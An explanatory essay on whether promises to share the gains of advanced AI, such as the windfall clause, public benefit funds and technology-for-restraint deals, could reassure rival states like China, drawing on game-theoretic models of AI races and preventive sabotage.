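# Pledges to share the benefits of advanced AI as reassurance to rival states

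## The fear of decisive advantage and the offer to share

Governments and companies that expect to build very powerful AI sometimes promise to share some of the gains with other countries. They may offer money, use of their models, computer chips or a stake in shared infrastructure. Most of these proposals are meant for poorer countries. A leader can also make the offer to a rival, hoping that a portion of the gains will give the rival less reason to try to stop the project while the leader keeps its lead. Whether that works depends largely on whether rivals care more about receiving the benefits of AI or about controlling it.

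In practice the rivals are the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). American officials describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes both statements and adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

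### What a rival has to fear

The fear is of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, whatever they do. The usual account of how AI could produce one starts with AI that does AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine a system that works at about 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times and set to design its own successor. Even if this sped research up only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a rival that started a few months behind might never catch up. The leader could then use the same systems to develop weapons. The most alarming developments would be those that cancelled a rival's nuclear deterrent, such as a way to track every submarine and mobile launcher, or a missile defence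 that stopped any missiles that survived a first strike.

Nobody knows whether advanced AI could give one state a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes this as "not at all clear", because the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to below a disastrous level, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But a rival's leaders could act without proof if they thought the danger was real enough.

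A deal would suit both sides but fails because of a *commitment problem*, meaning that one side will later be free to break it. The leader can promise today to treat its rival decently, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is far stronger. The rival can foresee this and may prefer *preventive action* to a deal, meaning sabotage or attack now, while it still has a chance of success.

Patell and Guest model this as a simple game. If the rival attacks now, it loses *c*. If it waits and the leader uses its advantage to subjugate it, it loses *V*, which is larger than *c*. If it waits and the leader holds back, it loses nothing. If the rival thinks the chance of subjugation is *p*, its expected loss from waiting is *pV*, so it is better off attacking once *p* exceeds *c*/*V*. If the loss from war is a quarter of the loss from subjugation, the threshold is 25%. Patell and Guest point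 out that *p* depends on three separate guesses: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader will get one, and whether the leader would use it to destroy others. A rival that puts each of these at one half gets 12.5%, which is below the threshold, so it waits.

A sharing pledge can be added to the same calculation, though Patell and Guest do not include one. If the leader offers a gift worth *b*, which the rival receives only if it waits and the leader holds back, the threshold rises to (*c* + *b*)/(*V* + *b*). With *c* at 25, *V* at 100 and *b* at 25, it rises from 25% to 40%, so the gift makes the rival somewhat more willing to wait. If the rival puts the loss of its independence at 1,000, the same gift raises the threshold from 2.5% to just under 5%. The gift still helps, but a government that frightened will probably attack anyway. The whole effect depends on the rival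 believing that the gift will arrive after the leader has pulled ahead.

Between nuclear powers *c* is enormous, which is one reason to doubt that anybody would attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they are not sure that cyberattacks would work. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think a strike would become much more likely if the other side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

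Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (former head of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) are much surer that states would act. They argue that the great powers already live under *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, in which any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project before it finishes. Rivals could escalate from espionage to tampering with training runs, then to open cyberattacks on cooling or power plants, and finally to strikes on the datacentres themselves. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation, MAIM threatens sabotage in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this standoff safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building datacentres far from cities and allowing inspections. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t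 work*, object that MAIM lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated AI research is such a line, and that threats can deter without a precise one.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention sharing benefits with rival states only in their last paragraph, where "negotiated benefit-sharing" accompanies a slow, multilaterally supervised move to superintelligence during a period of détente. In their scheme, deterrence comes first and makes sharing possible. Without deterrence, Hendrycks and Khoja write, Russia "would not take solace in American assurances" that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful ends. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses a related problem for citizens at home. A government that hands out wealth could later withhold it, so the paper would also give each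 person a key to a portion of computing power that nobody else could activate. It does not extend the idea to foreign states, but the same problem applies to them.

### Reassurance and its price

*Reassurance* covers the steps a state takes to convince a rival that it does not intend to attack or dominate it. Words alone do little, because a state with hostile aims would say the same things. A *costly signal* can be more informative because it is an act that a hostile state would find too costly to fake. Patell and Guest sort these signals into four kinds, based on when the state bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. A sharing pledge can take any of these forms.

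| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | What it would look like in a sharing pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to share, with disgrace for dropping it |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does afterwards | A large payment handed over at once |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Payments that fall due every year |
| Reducible | Now, with recovery if it behaves | Chips housed abroad, where the host could seize them |

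The examples in the last column are mostly not Patell and Guest's own, though they do propose housing chips abroad. They have little faith in sunk and installment costs as signals, because a leader that meant to dominate would gladly bear either one to avoid an attack while it finished its project. The rival therefore learns nothing from seeing the leader bear them. This is a problem for sharing pledges, because a gift of money is mostly a sunk cost. The gift may still be worth having, and it may make waiting more attractive, as in the sum above, but it is poor evidence of good intentions. Patell and Guest rate reducible costs higher, since the leader loses something real if it turns on its rivals, but they admit that hardly any government has tried using them.

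### Giving up dominance or sharing its fruits

A government in the lead can address its rivals' fear directly by renouncing dominance. It could decline to build the most powerful systems, or deliberately keep a balance of capabilities with its rivals. In theory, there is a strong case for doing this jointly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a two-country race and puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80% if both race at full speed and 27% if both pause for 12 months while continuing safety work. A leader that pauses alone for 12 months gets nearly the same result, 29%, but the follower would overtake it if it paused any longer. A joint pause can run longer because the gap between the two countries stays fixed. These results assume that the danger ends once the first country has gone through its takeoff. Under that assumption, a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, but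 if the follower must still go through its own takeoff, the risk is 79%.

Patell and Guest examine a less drastic option, which they call restraint. The United States might well acquire the advantage, but would bind itself not to use it to threaten any other country's survival. They see this as self-interest, since a preventive war would badly harm the United States even if it won. They also note that at points in the Cold War the United States shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than the ability to win.

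The offer to share asks even less of the leader than restraint does. The leader keeps its lead, and may keep its freedom to use it, while promising other states something in return for their patience. This understandably appeals to a government that has told its voters it intends to win. But the offer doesn't address what the rival fears, as restraint at least does. Patell and Guest do think shared gains might partly offset rivals' fear of coercion, for example if American AI helped to eradicate diseases.

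### What there is to share, and with whom

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the standard survey of the options. It groups the things a leader could share by their place in the production of AI.

A pledge could cover the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the profits. The resources are computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pool computing power, as European states pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise cloud computing, which the provider can cut back or withdraw. Other states could use finished systems through apps, paid connections to a company's servers, or *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, so nobody can withdraw access afterwards.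 An *access guarantee* is a promise that other states may keep using certain models, chips or services. A company or a public fund could pass on profits as cash or shares. The best-known proposal for sharing profits is the windfall clause, under which an AI firm commits in advance to give away a set share of any extremely large profits.

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for sharing. The first is to bring growth and better services to low- and middle-income countries. The second is to help those countries develop and regulate the technology themselves instead of depending on foreign suppliers. The third is geopolitical. A leading state can use sharing to win partners, get others to adopt safety standards, strengthen common defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, or make a race less dangerous by reducing the harm to those who lose it.

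Two of the three motives have nothing to do with rivals, and the geopolitical one mostly concerns friends and undecided countries. The report by Dennis and colleagues runs to more than forty pages but has only a few sentences on reassuring rivals. They suggest that the United States, if it held an extremely dominant position, might offer rivals restricted and conditional sharing to assure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They warn that this would pose greater political and security problems than other sharing programmes. A summary of the report by Clare, Manning and Dennis, published under the same title, lists four geopolitical aims but not the reassurance of rivals. Rivals were also left out in practice in January 2025, when people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China, Russia, Iran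 and North Korea.

The arguments for sharing apply less well to a rival great power than to a poor country. A poor country worries that it may get too little of the technology, and giving it more at least partly addresses that. A rival great power can build or buy much of the technology itself, and worries about who will be in charge.

### Benefits and power

GovAI uses "benefit sharing" to cover everything from cash to chips, but a narrower definition is more helpful for discussing rivals. Here, *benefit sharing* means giving others gains from AI without much changing the balance of power between giver and receiver. For example, the United States could sell China a new cancer drug, designed with American AI, at cost. *Power sharing* means giving others capabilities or decision rights that do change that balance. The United States would be sharing power if it gave China the weights of its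 best model or a veto over the training of the next one.

Most real offers share some power along with the benefits. Even money, seemingly the purest benefit, can buy chips and engineers, and a large enough payment that the giver could never stop would make the receiver a stronger state. The same computing power can run a hospital's software or train a military model. The terms matter as much as what is shared. If the receiver uses a model through a company's own servers, the giver can cut off access, but it can't do so once the receiver has a copy of the weights. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits and then loses them can end up more dependent and exposed than before, and that a leading state could use this to extract concessions. A cautious rival might turn down a generous offer for that reason.

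Disagreement about pledges to rivals comes down to three questions. The first is what a rival fears losing. If it mainly fears losing wealth and a place in the new economy, sharing can make up much of the loss, but if it fears losing the ability to decide its own affairs, no payment may be enough. The second is whether a promise can bind a state that has become far stronger than everyone it made the promise to. The third is whether sharing strengthens the rival. Dennis and colleagues note that sharing technology can narrow the gap and tempt a trailing state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, so the leader may be afraid to make an offer big enough to reassure its rival.

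## Sharing profits to lower the stakes of the race

A team that would lose everything by coming second has good reason to cut corners or sabotage whoever is ahead. If coming second still pays reasonably well, the team has less to lose by being careful. This is the best argument for promising a rival part of the profits from AI. It applies even between governments that dislike each other, but only if the loser cares mainly about things that money can replace.

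### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) sets out the best-known scheme in detail. Private firms that build or use powerful AI would sign a contract with a *distributor*, an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. A firm would owe small amounts in any year when its pre-tax profits passed 0.1% of gross world product (everything the world economy produces that year), and large amounts only above about 1%. The small payments would let the firm and the distributor practise while little is at stake, and would make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant the contract seriously.

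The rates, which O'Keefe and colleagues offer only as an illustration, rise in steps, like income tax brackets. The table applies them to a firm whose profits equal 5% of world output.

| Slice of profits (share of world output) | Rate | Amount owed (share of world output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.8% (on the 4 points between 1% and 5%) |
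| Above 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Total | | 0.809% |

A firm with profits equal to 5% of world output would owe 0.809% of world output, or about 16% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues use a forecast of $268 trillion for world output in 2060, in 2010 dollars. On that forecast, the firm would earn $13.4 trillion and pay out about $2.2 trillion. They found no firm in history with profits above 1% of world output. In 2018, only Saudi Aramco's profits were above 0.1%, and Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06%.

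O'Keefe and colleagues lean towards distributing the money worldwide, but they leave open whether each state or each person should get the same amount, and whether poor countries should come first. If every person on earth received an equal amount, China, with roughly a sixth of the world's people, would receive a little under 3% of the firm's profits. China also produces roughly a sixth of the world's output, so the money would be worth about 0.8% of its GDP, which is less than its official defence budget. That is enough to matter to a finance ministry, but it seems unlikely to settle a decision about sabotage or war.

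O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause mainly out of concern about mass unemployment and about a few shareholders taking most of the gains, not to reassure a great power. But they hope it would also calm politics, including international politics, before any firm paid anything, because people who expect a share of the gains have less to fear. They also think a government would be slower to seize a foreign company that had promised to compensate the country's people. One of their precedents is Union Minière, a Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo and made so much money from the atomic bomb project that it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

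The windfall clause would not change who controls advanced AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and set aside the question of who should control it as a harder one. Even if the firm paid in shares, the shares would carry no votes. The clause is therefore about as pure a case of benefit sharing as anyone has proposed, and a good test of how much sharing benefits can lower the stakes of the race without sharing power.

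### Racing with less to lose

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple model of why teams in a race cut corners. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. When μ is large, capability matters much more than corner-cutting.

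The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If another team succeeds, a loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the winner. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning when it would otherwise have lost is worth *s* × *e*, so trimming gains it ε*se*/μ. But the team also runs an extra risk of ε whenever it would have won anyway, which is one time in *n*, so trimming costs it ε/*n*. It stops when the gain equals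 the cost, which gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*), capped at 1.

With two teams and μ = 1, enmity of 1 gives safety of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Making defeat half as bad, by lowering enmity to 0.5, raises safety to 1 and removes the danger completely in this version of the model.

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a single number, but a government that loses an AI race could lose both income and security. Suppose its enmity is 0.9, made up of 0.3 for lost income and 0.6 for lost security. Without sharing, two such teams choose a safety level of about 0.56. If each promises to make up all of the other's lost income, and each believes the other, enmity falls to 0.6 and safety rises to about 0.83. The chance of disaster drops from 44% to 17%, without either side giving up any power.

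The size of the improvement depends a lot on the other assumptions. The table shows safety with and without full compensation for lost income, with μ fixed at 1 and total enmity at 0.9.

| Race | Safety without sharing | Safety with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capabilities unknown, lost income 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Two teams, capabilities unknown, lost income 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Five teams, capabilities unknown, lost income 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
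| Two teams, capabilities known to all, lost income 0.3 | 0.37 (average) | 0.52 (average) |

The last row uses a different formula because it assumes that everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader can then work out how many precautions it can take before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to overtake. It sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*, so it takes very few precautions in a close race. American and Chinese companies can test each other's released models, and the two governments spy on each other, so this row is probably closer to their situation than the others. Sharing still helps in this case, but about half of races go wrong even with it.

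Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to the other side's victory. A government that expects subjugation might feel that way, and compensation for lost income would then matter very little. The model also doesn't let teams sabotage competitors or start wars. A team that fears losing can only race harder, so the model captures the danger of a careless winner but not of a preventive attack.

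### How much the winner would have to give

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, put a windfall clause into this model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize to agreed causes. Everybody, winner included, has some *donation enmity* towards those causes, written *d* here. If *d* is 0.3, seeing the prize go to them is 30% as bad as a disaster. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can end up giving away its winnings while others keep theirs. Since the winner keeps less, there is less to race for, and the teams behave as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

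*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

Firms sign the clause if they expect to do better when everyone signs than when nobody does. Bova and colleagues consider two firms with enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2 that sign before they know which is ahead. These firms gain from pledging even the whole windfall, provided that donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4, because they avoid enough disasters to make up, on average, for the profits they give up. Signing is more attractive when the race is more dangerous. With enough competitors, firms would sometimes sign even if they would rather see a competitor win than give the prize to the agreed causes.

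Firms that sign before they know each other's capabilities have to pledge their whole windfall to guarantee full safety. If they wait until they know, they can pledge less. Suppose the leader would choose safety of 0.5 without a clause, and donation enmity is 0.4. A pledge of 62.5% of the windfall is just enough to make complete safety the leader's best choice, and it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. A late clause is possible whenever donation enmity is no more than 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the safety the leader would choose without a clause. In this example the limit is two thirds.

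These pledges are much larger than the ones O'Keefe and colleagues sketched. Under their brackets, a firm earning 5% of world output would give away about 16% of its profits. In Bova and colleagues' formula, with enmity at 0.9 and donation enmity at 0.3, giving away that share lowers effective enmity only to about 0.79. In a two-team race with unknown capabilities, this raises safety from 0.56 to 0.63. A clause would have to give away most of the windfall to make the race much safer.

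A leader far enough ahead to take every precaution and still win has no reason to sign the clause, because it would cost money without making the leader any safer. The clause therefore appeals to leaders in close races, but a rival has most to fear from a leader that is far ahead.

Bova and colleagues assume that the whole prize, which can include market share or economic power, can be divided and given away. That is a fair approximation for two companies, but a state's ability to defend itself is harder to split up and donate. Bova and colleagues also give every team the same donation enmity. Money paid to the Chinese treasury would suit Beijing very well, but Washington might think it nearly as bad as losing the race. A gift to malaria research would bother neither government much, and for the same reason it would do little to make up for defeat.

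It is also unclear how much signing such a pledge proves. O'Keefe and colleagues call it a costly signal of good intentions, but their case that companies would sign depends on the expected cost being low. Their example is a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, its expected payments are worth about $650 million today, only about 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015. They also use this low expected cost to answer shareholders who might sue. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, ask whether a corporate gift is reasonable and use the tax-deduction limit of 10% of income as a guide. A payment of 16% of profits looks excessive by that standard, but the expected cost on the day of signing does not.

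A firm can easily promise to share a windfall it doesn't expect to earn. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a firm's willingness to sign should count as evidence that it is *not* about to earn one, and they warn that firms will become less willing as the prospect gets closer. A rival government can reason the same way. It would learn much more from the signature of a company close to a breakthrough, but such a company has the least reason to sign.

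### Who gains more

Even generous, timely payments may fail to reassure a rival that judges its position by comparison with other states. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states often refuse deals that would make them better off because a partner would gain more. He wrote a state's utility as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's payoff and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap between them.

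In Grieco's formula, a gift always raises the rival's utility, since it increases the rival's payoff and reduces the leader's, but a small gift may not be enough to make the rival favor the project. Suppose an AI project is worth 100 to the leader, which gives *x* of it to the rival. The rival's utility is *x* − *k*(100 − 2*x*), compared with zero if the project never happens, so it prefers the project to go ahead only if *x* is at least 100*k*/(1 + 2*k*). A rival with *k* = 0.5 needs 25, one with *k* = 1 needs 33, and one that cares almost only about the gap needs close to 50. Under the equal division per person described earlier, China would get less than 3, which would be enough only if its *k* were about 0.03 or lower.

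Two replies to Grieco appeared in 1991, and both apply less well to AI than to trade. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* argued that states needn't care about gaps in gains for their own sake. They worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could turn it into military force against them. Where war would be too destructive to be worth fighting, they stop worrying and cooperation becomes possible. This is encouraging for nuclear powers, as long as their deterrents work. But both Powell's and Grieco's arguments imply that a rival should care a great deal about the gap if it expects the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

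AI profits are also unusually easy to turn into power. A company that gives away 16% of a windfall still has 84% to spend on chips, which can train the next model, and its government can use that model for military research. A rival state that receives the payments could grow richer every year while becoming weaker relative to the company's country, and it might reasonably see the money as compensation for its own decline.

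Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* shows that concern about relative gains loses most of its force as the number of states grows. With many partners, a state that falls a little behind one of them by cooperating may move ahead of others. The concern is strongest between two states that matter to each other far more than anyone else does, which fairly describes the United States and China in AI. Snidal's argument therefore gives better grounds for sharing with countries such as India or Brazil, which are not trying to win the race, than for sharing with a rival.

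Profit sharing looks most promising for a rival that fears poverty more than attack, or that trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it whatever AI can do. For a rival that thinks it might lose its independence, the 0.3 for lost income in the worked example is probably too high, and the second row of the table is a better guide than the first.

### If the winner does not pay

All of these calculations assume that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues call an early clause credible, meaning only that a firm would not want to leave it during the race, after learning who is ahead. Once a firm has won, the commitment problem returns, and the losers have to rely on the courts to make it pay.

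A court might be able to do little about a broken windfall clause. In English law, and under broadly similar rules in other common-law countries, the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which should put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. But damages cover only losses that both parties could see were "not unlikely" when they signed, and courts award nothing for purely speculative losses. A windfall clause covers an event that everyone involved called improbable. If a firm broke the contract before the profits arrived, for example by licensing its technology to a company that had not signed, the distributor would have to prove that the windfall was coming, and would need the firm's own technical records to do so.

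A court can also order a party to do what it promised, which lawyers call *specific performance*. The court may refuse if the promise was a gift or if it thinks damages are enough. It will not force a firm to break a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith. The firm can therefore decide whether to default by estimating its odds in court. If it owes $100 billion and thinks it has a 40% chance of losing, the expected cost of defaulting is about $40 billion plus legal fees.

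Better drafting would make the promise easier to enforce. The distributor could give the firm something in return for it. The contract could also leave the valuation of losses to a panel of experts named in advance, though the firm would push for sceptics on the panel. Payment in shares is safer than payment in cash, because courts may regard a particular company's shares as irreplaceable and order the company to hand them over. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving distributors an ownership stake, making the firm pay their legal costs, and giving them access to any AI that would help the firm in court. They concede that the firm, as one of the most powerful organisations in the world, might bribe or threaten the people enforcing the contract.

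A foreign government would be in a weaker position than an ordinary distributor. It would normally need American courts to reach an American company's assets, and Washington could forbid the payment outright, as its sanctions already do for many payments to Iran and North Korea. Taxation could have the same effect less openly. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract cannot stop a state from taxing the windfall. They would like a well-designed global tax to replace the clause, but not a badly designed national one, and they admit that this distinction would be very hard to write into a contract. The home government could therefore take most of the money for its own citizens without the company breaking its promise.

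### What the companies have promised

No leading AI company has adopted the windfall clause as O'Keefe and colleagues wrote it. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it became a "capped-profit" company whose first-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the controlling nonprofit, whose stated mission was to benefit all of humanity.

OpenAI dropped the cap in a reorganisation completed in October 2025. Investors received ordinary shares, and the nonprofit kept a stake of about 26%. OpenAI had argued that investors willing to supply enough money wanted conventional equity. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried about this kind of pressure, since promising away its largest profits makes a firm less attractive to investors. In an extreme windfall, the cap would have sent most of the money to the nonprofit, while the stake would send about a quarter.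 OpenAI made the change years before any windfall and did not have to break a contract with the intended beneficiaries.

OpenAI next offered the US government a 5% stake worth tens of billions of dollars, and chief executive Sam Altman wanted other large AI companies to do the same, according to Euronews' *OpenAI offers the US government a 5% ownership stake* (July 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the reported figure at between 1% and 5%. The shares would start a Public Wealth Fund that paid returns to citizens, and the company had been discussing it with the White House for more than a year. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Altman had also talked to Senator Bernie Sanders about a similar fund. Chow's *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (2026) reports that a few days after the offer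 became public, President Trump said AI companies would make "a contribution to the people of our country" but would not explain what form it would take.

The beneficiaries of this arrangement are American citizens. From the Chinese government's perspective, it might make matters worse, because a government that owns 5% of OpenAI and pays its voters out of the returns has another reason to want OpenAI to win.

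On 18 October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). For every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline, the board may add another 2%. This resembles a variant in which a firm's obligations depend on its market value. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that variant especially promising because a firm can hide its profits more easily than its share price. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026), which makes 5% worth about $75 billion.

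Anthropic's founders have separately said that they will give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the public offering. This promise is not currently legally binding, according to 张's *Anthropic七位创始人近乎平分股权*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the "public good", including the founders' gifts and a scheme that matches employees' donations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

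Unlike the windfall clause, the fund doesn't depend on profits larger than any company has ever earned, and shares set aside now are harder to withhold than cash promised for later. But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an outside distributor that could take the firm to court. The board also decides whether the fund ever receives the extra 2%.

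Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to established nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company rules out lobbying and political gifts, in the United States or abroad. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has settled who will choose the beneficiaries. Some of Anthropic's money may well reach people in other countries, since nonprofits working on global health and extreme poverty also hope for a share of its employees' donations. But the plan gives no foreign government a claim on the fund, and Beijing could not count on it to benefit the Chinese public.

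## Access and technology in exchange for restraint

Money helps a rival only while the payments continue, and it doesn't help the rival keep up in AI. The leading state can instead offer its technology, or access to it, in exchange for restraint. The rival stops pursuing the most dangerous systems and receives part of what the leader learns as it develops AI. The precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear energy.

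### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), who had earlier led the writing of *The Windfall Clause*, proposes such a bargain for AI in *Chips for Peace*. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of a club open to most governments willing to follow its rules. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to a common safety standard. Those that gained most from AI would share the gains, especially with poorer members. All members would help keep high-risk systems away from non-members, mainly through export controls on chips, cloud computing and model weights.

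A recipient could choose from options including subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for its engineers, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in setting these options, partly because China may offer technology on easier terms. Inspectors from a central organisation, fellow members conducting reviews, and the intelligence services of the strongest members would look for cheating. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and therefore its supply of frontier chips and software.

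The threat of expulsion depends on who makes the chips. When O'Keefe wrote, the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML could build the machines that print them.

China's place in Chips for Peace is unsettled. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, but concedes that the scheme would be "seriously weakened" without China if China succeeded in building its own chip industry. Until then, China would mostly experience the scheme as a coalition that denies it hardware. Members would urgently need to invite China only once that denial had stopped working, so Beijing has strong reason to develop its own chips first.

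Like any offer of technology, the proposal also has to account for defection. If a member can leave with the chips and weights it has received, sharing defeats the purpose of the club. Sharing therefore has to be, in O'Keefe's words, "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". *Chips for Peace* does not explain how sharing could be both.

### A deal with nobody to enforce it

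Expulsion works on states that depend on the club more than it depends on them. A deal between two great powers has to be one that each side prefers keeping to breaking. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models when that could happen. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shares civilian nuclear know-how and checks that states are not using it for weapons. The paper is a July 2022 draft labelled "preliminary", and its page on GovAI's website lists no later version.

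The model has two players, a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of knowledge about AI. The leader's stock is larger by *G* discoveries. Each period has three steps.

1. Each player decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν. It also causes an accident with probability φ, which costs *both* players λ, whoever was at fault.
2. Each discovery that goes beyond what anyone knew before has a probability θ of being the breakthrough, called transformative AI. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. Once one player has it, neither has any more moves. The winner gains τ in every later period and the loser pays κ.
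3. If there is no breakthrough, the player with more knowledge decides how much of the difference to share.

Ordinary discoveries are also valuable, each worth α per period. The players split this value equally if both know the discovery, and a player that knows it alone takes all of it. A leader that shares a discovery therefore loses α/2 in every later period. The laggard gains the same amount and runs no risk of accidents from the discovery, because the leader has already tested it.

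If neither player reacts to what the other has done, both race. But they can also keep to a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays at *G*. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does research, both race from then on. Under the deal, the leader is guaranteed to reach the breakthrough first and has only its own accidents to worry about. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, but gives up its chance of winning.

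### Why cash fails where knowledge can work

If the leader offered money for the same restraint and paid a lump sum, the laggard could take the money and carry on racing. If it paid in instalments, the laggard would fall further behind every year, because it would have stopped learning while the leader continued. As the gap grew, the leader would have less to fear from a race and would be willing to pay less. Once the laggard was too far behind to race effectively, the payments would stop.

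The laggard can foresee this and would start racing again just before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying a little earlier, and the laggard would respond by racing earlier still. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first payment, so neither side agrees to the deal. This is the commitment problem, with a clear reason for the leader to stop paying. The problem is worse for the windfall clause, since the money falls due only after somebody has won.

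Sharing knowledge avoids the unravelling because the gap between leader and laggard never widens. Even after a hundred periods, the laggard's threat to re-enter the race is as strong as it was at the start. The leader keeps sharing because it would still be worse off if it stopped.

Cash can also work in the model. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last so long that the laggard does not want to give them up, and for some parameter values cash works where knowledge does not. Stafford and Trager find that knowledge has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. Ordinary progress in AI is quick, but people who think the breakthrough is close have reason to give this result less weight.

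### How far behind the laggard has to be

Stafford and Trager find that a large lead makes a deal easier only when ordinary discoveries have little value. In that case, a laggard that is far enough behind has little hope of winning, so it either gives up on its own or accepts a deal, which the leader honours to avoid accidents caused by the laggard. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.

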